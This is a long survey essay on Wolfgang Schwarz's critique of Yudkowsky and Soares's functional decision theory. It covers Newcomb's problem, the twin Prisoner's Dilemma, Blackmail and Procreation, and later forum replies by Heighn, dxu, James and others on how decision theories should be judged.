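# Replies to Wolfgang Schwarz's Critique of Functional Decision Theory

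## What Schwarz objected to in December 2018

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies advanced AI, proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to the two standard theories of rational choice. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, and in December 2018 he published much of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. People have been replying ever since in the post's comments, on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a discussion forum where Yudkowsky is a well-known writer.

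Decision theory is about how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. The usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and FDT all use this rule, but they differ in which probabilities they use.

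### One problem, three theories

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of the disagreement. Robert Nozick first published it in 1969, and Neal (2026) remarks in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have not led to a consensus. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor with a 99% record put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has already gone, and the contents can no longer change.

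Under EDT, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected payoff, using probabilities conditional on the act. If she takes one box, box B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (The $999,000 printed in the paper is an error.) If she takes two, box B is only 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and she therefore takes one box.

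Under CDT, she should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. Nothing she does now can fill or empty box B, so she uses the same probability *f* of a full box for both options. One-boxing is worth *f* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *f* is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor will usually have predicted this, and she will usually leave with $1,000.

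An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function. She asks what the world would be like if that function returned "one-box" and if it returned "two-box". The predictor's forecast rests on a model of the same function, so when she imagines a different output she imagines a different forecast too. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, and she takes one box. She need not believe that her choice causally affects the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly they will agree. They call this link subjunctive dependence, which holds when two events both depend on the output of the same function, even if neither causes the other.

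In symbols, with *V* for value, *a* for an action and *x* for what the agent has observed, she maximises:

- EDT: $\mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{Obs}=x, \text{Act}=a)$
- CDT: $\mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{do}(\text{Act}=a), \text{Obs}=x)$
- FDT: $\mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{do}(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a))$

The *do* operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value and then changes only what lies downstream of it in a graph. For CDT the graph *G* shows causes. For FDT it also has to show logical connections, such as the one between an agent's function and a prediction of it. *P* stands for the agent's probabilities. In the FDT formula, the observation *x* is an input to the function, whereas in EDT and CDT it is evidence that rules possibilities out. Much of what Schwarz dislikes follows from this difference.

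EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem but not in general. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the usual reading of EDT the agent should abstain, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. Under FDT, as under CDT, she should smoke, since the cancer involves no model of her decision and does not vary with her function's output. (The authors consider this example "badly confused" and keep it for its historical importance.)

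### The four cases

Schwarz starts from what he calls standard lore in decision theory, that it would sometimes be better to be irrational. Three of his cases illustrate this. He offers the fourth, Procreation, as a counterexample to FDT.

In Newcomb's Problem with Transparent Boxes, the left box holds $1,000, the right box holds a million or nothing, and the participant can see which. A demon who is very good at predicting has filled the right box if she foresaw that the participant would take only that box. If the participant sees the million, both boxes together are worth $1,001,000 and the right one alone is worth $1,000,000. Under CDT, the participant should therefore take both. The same is true under EDT, since the contents are visible and the choice gives no further evidence about them. Under FDT, the participant should leave the $1,000 behind, because seeing the million settles only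 which output the participant is fixing, the one for the input "both boxes are full". With a 99% accurate predictor, and an agent who would take both boxes on finding the right one empty, the paper's formula puts the value of one-boxing at $990,010 and of two-boxing at $11,000.

Schwarz's wording of the problem is slightly looser than the paper's. In the paper, the predictor fills the box if the agent would take one box *on seeing both full*. An FDT agent who sees an empty box in that version takes both, as any other agent would. Schwarz's remark that CDT agents also fare better in front of an empty box can therefore be true only under his own wording.

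In Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin, Twinky and her clone have been arrested. If both confess, each gets five years. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. Whatever the clone does, confessing shortens Twinky's sentence, either from one year to nothing or from ten years to five, so CDT recommends confessing. FDT recommends staying silent because the two run the same procedure, so Twinky compares only the outcomes in which they act alike, and one year is better than five.

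Schwarz first tells Blackmail as a story about Donald, who has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who has found out. In the starker version that people argue about, the victim faces ruin if a secret comes out, and can prevent it by paying the blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz clarified that the blackmailer predicts reactions extremely well but not infallibly, so even a committed refuser might receive a demand. He also clarified that the victim is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing cannot serve as a warning to others. Under CDT, the victim should pay. According to Schwarz, the victim should refuse under FDT, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed.

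The paper supports a more qualified answer. In its nearest case, Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the demand, so the FDT agent refuses. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so she pays. (The paper prints 0.011%, another slip.) If the demand were $1 and the damage the same, refusing would be worthwhile only if the blackmailer made that mistake less than once in a million times. Schwarz's verdict therefore holds only if "extremely reliable" is read very strongly, a point that came up again in the comments years later.

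In Procreation, someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that doing so would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She would rather exist miserably than not exist. Under CDT, she should not procreate, because her choice now has no effect on her own birth. Schwarz argues that under FDT she should procreate, because if FDT recommended against it, her father might well have followed that advice and she would not exist. Following FDT therefore makes her life miserable, which she would have avoided by following CDT.

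Schwarz has the agent suppose that FDT in general recommends an act, to her father as well as to her. The formula in the FDT paper fixes the output for only one set of inputs, so it links father and child only if they share those inputs or if the graph *G* connects their outputs in some other way. The paper's prose is sometimes broader, and at one point it describes the agent as imagining the whole universe under a different FDT algorithm. Schwarz's reading therefore has some basis in the paper, but the formula doesn't require it, and later critics of the example disputed that the two decisions match.

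### Why Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong

Schwarz calls FDT's verdicts "insane". The blackmail victim has already received the demand and can't change that, so he considers it irrelevant that people who refuse to pay seldom get such demands. Schwarz did not consider this a strong objection. He finds it insane not to pay the blackmailer $1, Yudkowsky and Soares find it irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He has not wavered in his own judgement. In a later blog entry, he said he was generally happy with CDT and that two-boxing was clearly right, though he was unsure how to spell CDT out.

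Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that FDT agents end up with more utility. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent face the same $1 demand, the CDT agent does far better, but the FDT agent may come out ahead if one also counts how often each kind of agent receives such demands. He grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime by following FDT. But someone could set out to punish FDT agents, and agents need not be selfish. If Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she can stay silent under CDT, because silence never makes the total worse and may cut it from ten years to two. If Donald is proud enough to prefer exposure to paying, he will refuse under CDT as well. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others.

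Schwarz's remaining complaint is that FDT is unfinished. A function that returns "one-box" for a given input does so of mathematical necessity, so a conditional that begins "if it returned two-box" is a counterpossible, meaning that its "if" part is impossible. The paper does not explain how to work out probabilities under such a supposition, and Schwarz knew of no good model for doing it. He also did not see why FDT needs such suppositions, since an agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which is an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap. They say it is unclear how to define an operator that makes a logical sentence true, so they take the graph *G* as given, and they describe learning such graphs from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, while Schwarz suspects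 there may be nothing coherent to compute.

### Why the journal turned the paper down

Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but fell short of the other three standards he sets for a paper: clear writing, correct placement in the literature, and coherent arguments for its main claims. He did not hold its failure to convince him against it, since he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers either.

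Schwarz's longest complaint about clarity is that the paper confuses two questions: what would happen if the agent took one box, and what would happen if FDT's output were "one-box". Many defenders of CDT already ask the first. If FDT used that question too, it would be a version of CDT with an odd view of English, on which a person looking at an empty box could truly say "if I took only this, I would get a million". In Blackmail the two questions differ completely, since refusing looks good under FDT because of scenarios in which no demand arrives and nobody refuses anything. Schwarz recommended that the paper drop its claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently and discuss only FDT's output.

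Schwarz also objected that the paper left out two obvious predecessors, Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, both of which start from cases like Blackmail and the twins. The public version of the paper lists a 1994 article by Gauthier among its forerunners, but neither the book nor Fisher. The objection about Fisher is fair, since Schwarz's later post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* groups FDT with Fisher's theory.

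Schwarz thought several of the paper's claims lacked support. The paper says that FDT satisfies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the expected-utility recipe from more basic constraints on preference and belief. Schwarz doubted this, because the theorem needs coherent probabilities and supposing a mathematical falsehood seems to make them incoherent. He also found no neutral standard behind the repeated claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals, and he judged the criticism of those rivals largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. One example is the claim that an EDT agent who is certain she will do something must do it, because she cannot evaluate an alternative with probability zero. Schwarz pointed out that many authors deny that probability zero prevents such an evaluation.

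Some of this overlaps with his case against the theory, especially the silence about counterpossibles. Still, a convinced defender of FDT could accept nearly every item in the report, and most of the problems could have been fixed without changing Schwarz's mind about paying the $1.

Schwarz recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions. The paper had already been through one round, and the editors rejected it. He called that understandable, since highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions, and denied that outsider status was the reason. He thought a few more rounds of revision could probably have made the paper publishable. A commenter in the January 2019 LessWrong discussion, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, summarised the explanation as presentation and argumentation that were not good enough for the top journals. That explanation fits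 the fact that *The Journal of Philosophy* published a different defence of the same theory in May 2020. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT alongside new counterexamples to EDT and CDT.

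## Replies on the verdicts, 2019 to 2022

No public reply to Schwarz from Yudkowsky or Soares has turned up. Readers of LessWrong and of his own blog did answer him, mostly under pseudonyms. The commenter who raised his post on LessWrong in January 2019, in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, deliberately did not comment on the blog, partly because explaining FDT to Schwarz, a referee, outside the review process might make later drafts seem clearer to him than they were.

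### The impossible victim

That commenter's main complaint was that Blackmail is logically inconsistent. A blackmailer who can foresee the answer won't threaten someone who will refuse, so an FDT agent never faces the decision. The commenter argued that bad advice for an impossible situation doesn't count against a theory, and made the same objection to the transparent boxes case.

On the blog, a reader whom Schwarz addresses as artifax set out the argument in more detail. If the predictors never err, anyone who receives a blackmail demand can be certain that she will not do what FDT recommends, because otherwise she would not have received it. Similarly, if a CDT agent sees a million in the transparent box, it must be there because she sees it, yet it must also be absent because the demon foresaw that she would take both boxes. From these contradictory premises one can prove both that she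 should take one box and that she should take two, so artifax concluded that nobody should judge a theory by such a case.

Schwarz answered two days later that he had never meant the predictors to be infallible, so nothing in his cases was impossible. Several people on LessWrong made the same point. One pointed out that an FDT agent can still be blackmailed by someone who doesn't know what she is like, doesn't care, or is bad at predicting. A defender replied that an FDT agent is by stipulation known to expose blackmailers, so a demand would still be inconsistent. Someone answered that people do stupid things all the time. Another defence was that the paper concerns a formalised blackmailer, whose demand depends entirely on what the victim would do, but the paper also considers fallible blackmailers.

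Schwarz and his allies were right about this, because even at the paper's error rate of 0.09%, nine in every ten thousand people who would refuse the demand still receive it. The impossibility reply therefore works only for a case that Schwarz did not pose.

One defender in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)* retreated to the better position that an FDT agent pays when the demand doesn't depend on her policy, as in many real cases. She refuses only where committing to refuse makes demands rare enough for the commitment to be profitable on average. The defender's example was a gang selling "protection" to shopkeepers. An FDT shopkeeper would pay unless she realised that payments from all the shopkeepers who reason as she does would let the gang grow, and that a bigger gang would be worse than the risk of robbery.

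### dxu's hypothetical victim

A commenter called dxu tried to explain why the fact that people who refuse demands rarely receive them should matter to someone who has already received one. According to dxu, Schwarz was assuming that how you came to be in a situation is irrelevant to what you should do now that you are in it, an assumption so natural that he probably hadn't noticed it. dxu considered this assumption false and the root of CDT.

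The argument starts with an example in which Omega, an alien superintelligence, predicts how a chess game between you and Kasparov would go, and gives you $500 if he predicts that you would win. You never play the game, but whether you get the money depends on how you would have played, so an outcome can depend on something that never happens.

dxu then told the story from the point of view of the hypothetical player in Omega's prediction. You are going about your day when you find yourself in a white void, facing Kasparov across a chessboard. This "you" doesn't know that she is hypothetical, and her play determines whether the real you gets $500. If Omega predicts without running a simulation, she never exists, but dxu thought one could still describe her point of view, as novelists do with their characters.

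The last step applies this to Blackmail. The story leaves open whether the "you" who receives the demand is the real person or the one in the blackmailer's forecast. According to dxu, your decision settles that. If you pay, you are almost certainly real, and poorer. If you refuse, you are very probably a hypothetical victim in a world that is unlikely or even inconsistent, and your refusal has made it less likely that your real self ever faces the demand. On those terms refusing looks obviously better, though dxu admitted that it was unclear what it even means to talk about such selves.

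Other commenters also questioned this. One expected Schwarz to say that "you" in a problem statement refers to someone who is real within the problem. Another first took dxu to mean that a blackmailer who thinks about you creates a conscious simulation of you, and raised two objections. First, someone can predict that you will pay from your nervous body language, without creating a new mind. Second, if you really might be a simulation, and you care about the person it models, refusing can be the right choice even under CDT, because it would cause the blackmailer to leave that person alone. On rereading, the same commenter noticed that dxu's hypothetical self need not exist at all, even as a simulation, and thought this was worse, because you can wonder whether your mind runs on a computer, but it is hard to see how you could wonder whether you exist. "Cogito, ergo sum", the commenter wrote,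 adding that the FDT paper neither states nor defends a metaphysics on which such doubt makes sense, so philosophers could hardly be blamed for missing it.

Schwarz replied in May 2020, after a reader of his blog described dxu's comment to him. He agreed that he considers the history of a situation generally irrelevant to the right choice. dxu had conceded that this view was intuitive, and Schwarz found no argument against it in the comment. He was sure that he was the real version of himself and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. He thought he understood dxu's point, but he did not see why it was relevant to rational choice.

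The chess example shows that outcomes can depend on hypothetical behaviour, which Schwarz had already granted when he said that known FDT agents face fewer demands. But dxu also needs the claim that a person who receives a demand should be unsure whether she is real. Being able to tell a story from a character's point of view gives the reader no reason to suspect that she is the character. If the blackmailer is fallible, some real people also receive the demand and refuse, and dxu's reassurance is false for them.

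### Fred's wallet and the three pilots

A few days after that reply, a commenter whom Schwarz calls D proposed a version of the transparent boxes without the million. In Schwarz's tidied version, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She can't take it from him or harm him. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out what FDT would tell him to do on Friday, and that she would have given him only $10 if the answer had been to keep the money. Under FDT, Fred compares $11 with $10 and hands over the $9, although the full $20 is already in his wallet. D thought that one-boxing sounds right in the original partly because the prize is so large and taking both boxes seems greedy. A convinced defender of FDT can accept the verdict about Fred, since the structure is the same, but it is less intuitive than the verdict in the original.

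In November 2022, D replied again with a case that challenged Schwarz's 2018 statement that he knew of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. D described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that steer by majority vote, and Schwarz turned them into three human pilots who reason from the same data and vote on whether to continue or divert. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have impaired one of them. If the other two agree, a pilot's vote changes nothing. It matters only if they disagree, in which case something has gone wrong and diverting is better. So CDT seems to tell each pilot to vote to divert, and even a crew with no impaired pilot would abandon the flight. Schwarz found this "perplexing" and conceded that it looked like a Newcomb-type problem that would be fairly easy to set up.

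This did not help FDT much. D expected FDT to do even worse with the autopilots, because it would apply a hypothetical steering command to earlier moments too, contradicting the instrument readings. Schwarz came to understand the worry but wanted a simple example that confirmed it. He also thought that CDT's verdict depended on details of the causal structure that D had not supplied.

### How good the blackmailer has to be

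On 5 January 2022 Heighn, who has written a series of LessWrong posts explaining and defending FDT, published a reaction to Schwarz. It repeated the impossibility reply, which holds that FDT agents never end up in Blackmail, so what would happen to them there doesn't count. Schwarz answered in the comments that his blackmailer was fairly good at prediction but not perfect. (He also withdrew the word "insane" for the Twin case, though not for the others.) Heighn accepted the correction and worked out its consequences.

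Suppose that paying costs 1 unit of utility, refusing a demand costs 9, and receiving no demand costs nothing. The blackmailer foresees the victim's answer with probability *p* and makes a demand only if she expects payment. A payer therefore gets a demand with probability *p*, and a refuser with probability 1 − *p*. The expected utilities are:

- refusing: $p \times 0 + (1-p) \times (-9) = 9p - 9$
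- paying: $p \times (-1) + (1-p) \times 0 = -p$

The two are equal at *p* = 0.9. Above that, the FDT agent refuses, and below it she pays. If exposure does harm *R* and the demand is *d*, she refuses when $(1-p)R < pd$, which is to say when

$$p > \frac{R}{R+d}.$$

For a demand of $1 and a harm of $100,000, the threshold is about 0.99999. The FDT paper's calculation has a slightly different threshold because it assumes that someone who would pay always receives the demand, whereas Heighn's blackmailer sometimes overlooks such a person. The difference is negligible at these stakes.

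So if the predictor is only "fairly good", as Schwarz put it in 2022, the victim would pay the $1 under FDT, which is not the verdict he objects to. Artifax had argued that FDT still comes out ahead with fallible predictors because the situations where it does worse are less likely, but the calculation also shows that lower likelihood is not enough. If the blackmailer is right 99.9% of the time, a refuser rarely gets a demand, but her expected loss is $100, compared with about $1 for a payer.

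The blackmailer's accuracy must also come from targeting people who would pay. Rearranging the condition gives $p/(1-p) > R/d$, so payers must get demands more than 100,000 times as often as refusers do. A blackmailer who threatens everybody, in a population where almost everybody pays, will nearly always be right about her victims without any skill, and refusing would not protect anyone from her. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* (2023), made this point about a blackmailer with a failure rate of one in a googol (10 to the power of 100). If that rate is only the proportion of victims who refuse, the FDT agent pays.

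A commenter whom Schwarz calls James brought up the threshold again on his blog in October 2022, as one of several "major mistakes" in the post. James imagined a blackmailer who sometimes makes demands unconditionally and otherwise predicts correctly. If she does so 1% of the time and the harm is $100,000, refusing costs $1,000 on average, so the FDT agent pays any demand below $1,000 and refuses any above it. Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying $1, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. But he asked whether James denied that FDT recommends refusing some highly reliable but imperfect blackmailer and, if not, where the major mistake was. James showed that the post's account of when FDT recommends refusing was too simple, but Schwarz's argument needs only one case where it does.

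This arithmetic does not address Schwarz's reason for objecting. On Heighn's numbers with *p* = 0.95, a refuser expects to lose 0.45 and a payer 0.95, so refusing looks better. But the refuser's figure is low because she gets no demand nineteen times out of twenty. Schwarz is asking about the one time she does, when she loses 9 if she refuses and 1 if she pays, whatever *p* is. Heighn's calculation shows which disposition has the lower expected loss before anyone knows whether a demand will come. It shows what the victim should do now only if one assumes that the cases with no demand still count after a demand has arrived, which Schwarz denies.

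### Procreation

In Procreation, the agent may exist only because her father followed FDT. Heighn accepted in 2022 that FDT recommends having children here and that CDT does better, but argued that the comparison is unfair because only the FDT agent shares her father's decision theory, so the two agents face different problems. Eight days after Heighn's post, an unnamed commenter on Schwarz's blog made much the same complaint, arguing that the CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the FDT agent chooses between a bad life and no life.

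In Heighn's replacement, Procreation*, the father followed the same decision theory as the agent. FDT agents have children and live miserably. CDT agents would choose not to have children, but their fathers would have made the same choice, so the agents never exist. Since the agent prefers a miserable life to none, Heighn concluded that FDT wins.

Heighn also offered a mirror image of the original case, named ProcreationCDT in the 2023 post, in which the father followed CDT. FDT agents supposedly live happily without children there, while CDT agents don't exist. This can't be right, because the father makes the same choice whichever theory his child will follow. If he declined to have children, neither kind of child exists. If he had one by mistake, either kind of child would refrain from having children and be happy. In the original case, the two kinds of child do fare differently. An FDT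 father who had children could have a child of either kind, and the CDT child is happier because of what she chooses.

The critic who debated Heighn in 2023, omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, argued along these lines that FDT agents could do better in Procreation by following CDT and staying childless. Once the agent exists, her father's decision is behind her. omnizoid added that a decision theory is an account of what is rational in a situation and not of what kind of agent one would like to be. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, flatly disagreed with that last claim. (Heighn also mentioned having spoken to Soares many times, but did not report any answer from Soares to Schwarz.)

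Schwarz said in January 2019 that he could not see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation. They do better statistically in Procreation*, but only because the case has been changed and the comparison counts people who were never born. Anyone deliberating in Procreation* already exists. If she follows CDT, either her father must have made a mistake or she is wrong about him, and she can stay childless and be happy. Heighn's comparison again favours a disposition by including cases where nobody has a decision to make.

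Other defenders denied that the case makes sense. artifax asked why the father had children if doing so made him miserable. Presumably he had the same reason as his child, that his own existence depended on his father's following the same advice. The grandfather would need the same reason, and so would each ancestor before him. But the chain must begin with somebody whose existence did not depend on the recommendation, and that ancestor would have had no children, so nobody after him would exist. In a shorter version in 2022, James argued that the agent's existence depends on a choice like hers, but the case does not specify that her father's did. The father's situation must therefore have differed from hers, and James thought that any such difference would break the link between their decisions.

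Schwarz reminded James that the agent only has "reason to believe" that her father faced the same choice. This answers the charge that the regress makes the case inconsistent, because the agent may be mistaken about her father, or he about his, so no infinite line of ancestors has to exist. The case is also simple under CDT and EDT, since the agent already knows that she exists and would rather not be miserable.

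Whether FDT gives the verdict Schwarz says it does depends on the probability *q* that the father would have refrained if FDT had recommended refraining. Let a happy childless life be worth *h*, a miserable life *m* and non-existence zero, and assume that the agent certainly exists if FDT recommends having children. Under FDT, having children is then worth *m* and refraining is worth $(1-q)h$, so the agent should have children only if *q* is greater than $1 - m/h$. If a miserable life is nine-tenths as good as a happy one, *q* has to exceed only 10%. If it is a fifth as good, *q* has to exceed 80%. Schwarz stipulates that the agent highly values even a miserable existence, which lowers the threshold, but he gives no figure for his "significant probability".

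James and artifax are in effect arguing that *q* is zero for at least one member of the family. A commenter on Heighn's 2023 post also doubted the link, asking how closely the two decisions were correlated and whether the father had ever simulated his child. Schwarz told James that he still thought he was right about Procreation but was willing to be corrected if someone showed him a proper application of FDT and not "hand-wavy remarts about entanglement". None of these replies explains how to work out *q*.

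## The dispute over which agents do better, 2022 to 2026

The case for FDT rests largely on the claim that agents who follow it end up better off. Whether they do depends on which agents are compared. Suppose the boxes are transparent, the demon predicts correctly 99% of the time, and each participant takes the same number of boxes whatever she sees. One-boxers then average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, as they do when box B is opaque. But two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers who saw the same thing. Those who saw a million left with $1,001,000 if they took both boxes and $1,000,000 if they took one, while those who saw an empty box left with $1,000 or nothing. Two-boxers are still $979,000 behind overall, because 99% of one-boxers saw a million and only 1% of two-boxers did.

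Nobody disputes these figures. In January 2019 Schwarz told artifax that an average over a whole population was not an adequate test of a decision theory. He preferred to compare how well theories do across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, but he admitted he couldn't prove it was the better test.

Schwarz went further in 2021 in *Why ain'cha rich?*, which discusses a book by Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT. He argues that comparisons of wealth matter only if everyone faces the same choice. In his example, he hosts a dinner where supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but that is no evidence for CDT. Ahmed judges whether two people face the same choice by what they know when they choose. Schwarz requires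 every relevant fact outside their control to be the same, including what is in the boxes. Defenders of FDT treat someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box as facing the same choice, though Schwarz was unsure what their general rule was. He had no neutral argument for his own rule and thought that nobody else had one either.

EDT can also do badly on long-run averages. In an example Schwarz takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, and a perfect predictor tells you beforehand whether your bet will win. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox either way, since winning $2 beats winning $1 and losing $1 beats losing $2. A CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents per game on average, while the EDT agent loses 70 cents.

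### Heighn's appeal to the utilities

Heighn thought that the numbers in a problem determine which agent does better. Heighn argued in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* that in the Twin case, an FDT agent and her twin each serve one year, while a CDT agent and her twin each serve five. A commenter agreed that staying silent was right but did not agree that performance could show it. The commenter quoted the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, who had written that there is no agreed metric for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem, and that choosing a metric is probably as hard as choosing a theory. Heighn replied that the Twin case has a clear measure of performance, "the utilities".

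The utilities measure how bad one year in prison is compared with five, but they don't determine whether to compare silence with confession assuming the clone does the same, or with the clone's choice held fixed, as CDT does.

Heighn also suggested an experiment to show that EDT is wrong, using a case called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Under EDT she pays, because paying would be evidence that she has no termites. Heighn imagined a thousand people in this situation, half of them with termites. If all of them are payers, the average loss is $500,500, and if all are refusers, it is $500,000, so refusing does better. But a defender of EDT can insist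 on counting only the people who got a letter, among whom payers lost $1,000 each and refusers lost $1,000,000 each. The result therefore depends on whom the experiment counts, which was Oesterheld's point.

Schwarz withdrew the word "insane" in the Twin case, which he called tricky because it is a Newcomb problem. But he said he was still a two-boxer and still thought FDT's advice was wrong, and his concession did not concern the measure of success. He also bet that most people would share his intuitions about Blackmail, Procreation and the transparent boxes, and thought a counterintuitive theory needs better arguments than an intuitive one.

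### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz proposed instead keeping CDT and building agents who care about other people or are too proud to pay a blackmailer. He suggested that evolution could have produced cooperation in the same way. Heighn objected that a decision problem comes with its utilities, so anyone who changes them is solving a different problem. Heighn also found the changes ad hoc because each problem requires a different one, with Twinky needing sympathy and Donald needing spite.

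Schwarz answered that changing the problem was the point. He was asking how to build an agent who does well for herself in realistic situations, and he thought that agents who care about others and their own integrity would often do this better than egoists. Heighn was not persuaded, and argued that if a game-playing program is bad at chess, one should teach it chess.

A designer can legitimately use Schwarz's method, and can check it by counting years served instead of using the altered utilities. Two CDT twins who care about each other can serve one year each, whereas two selfish ones serve five. But this doesn't help Twinky, who is already selfish, follows CDT and serves five years. Schwarz's caring agent would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he accepted because he thought the situation practically never arises. A designer could add a dislike of taking the second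 box, strong enough to outweigh $1,000, but that would be the kind of patch Heighn complained about.

### James's unit tests

James, who had challenged the blackmail case on Schwarz's blog in October 2022, proposed a stricter standard modeled on unit tests, the small trials with a definite right result that programmers use to check their code. Each decision theory would be a program that takes a thought experiment and returns a strategy, and each thought experiment would be a program that takes a strategy and returns a score. A theory passes a test if its strategy gets the highest possible score. James claimed that only FDT passes every test, and argued that it wouldn't matter that the tests were contrived, because a theory that alone passed all of them should also do better in ordinary life. James added that changing the utility function would erase the distinction between goals and strategies,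 leave no standard for judging theories, and mean giving up on ever building a provably correct artificial general intelligence.

Schwarz replied that FDT was still only a sketch and that, more importantly, "someone needs to decide what counts as success". By his own standard, FDT failed every test in his post. (He also remarked that the hubris of its defenders was another reason why academic philosophers paid it little attention.)

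James was right that writing a case as code would bring out missing details, such as what a fallible blackmailer does when she isn't predicting correctly. But it would not answer Schwarz, because the two sides disagree about which of two precise programs to run. If the program for the transparent boxes starts before the demon makes her prediction, one-boxing scores $990,000 on average and passes. If it starts with the participant looking at a million dollars, two-boxing scores $1,001,000 and passes.

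### Newcomb's Revenge

Also in 2022, Schwarz published a case meant to show that one-boxers need not do better even on average. He had noticed while teaching that many of his one-boxing students would leave the $1,000 behind even with transparent boxes, because they reasoned that committing to one box makes the million likely. Schwarz agrees that someone who knows in advance that the predictor is coming should bind herself to take one box if she can. She will later carry out her plan without deciding anything. Other people have no idea whether they will ever meet such a predictor. The argument that they should also make themselves one-boxers, just in case, assumes that being a one-boxer makes a difference only in Newcomb problems.

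In Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again sees a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box. This time the demon has tried to work out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's Problem. She put a million in the opaque box if she expected two-boxing there, and nothing if she expected one-boxing. Everyone now takes both boxes, FDT agents included, as Schwarz confirmed when a reader asked. If the demon is right, someone disposed to one-box in the original problem gets $1,000 and someone disposed to two-box gets $1,001,000. With demons who are right 99% of the time, the averages are:

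| Disposition in Newcomb's Problem | Newcomb's Problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box | $11,000 | $991,000 |

A person who was going to meet Newcomb's predictor and the vengeful demon once each would do $1,000 better as a two-boxer. One-boxers do better only if the predictor is at least about 0.1% more common than the vengeful demon. Schwarz thought the two were equally far-fetched and saw no way to tell which one a person was more likely to meet.

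Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this kind of case in their 2017 FDT paper, which sets aside a mind reader who pays a million to people who would two-box in Newcomb's Problem. They limit their claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals to fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They grant that an agent following any theory can be punished for what she would do in some other problem. Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by their definition, since two people can each take both boxes and leave with very different sums.

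Schwarz didn't see why the Revenge was any less fair than the original Newcomb's Problem, because each demon rewards a disposition. But in Newcomb's Problem the predictor responds to a forecast of the choice the agent is making, and anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. In the Revenge, nothing the agent could do would have made the demon fill the box. So the case refutes the loose claim that FDT agents generally do better, but not the paper's restricted claim.

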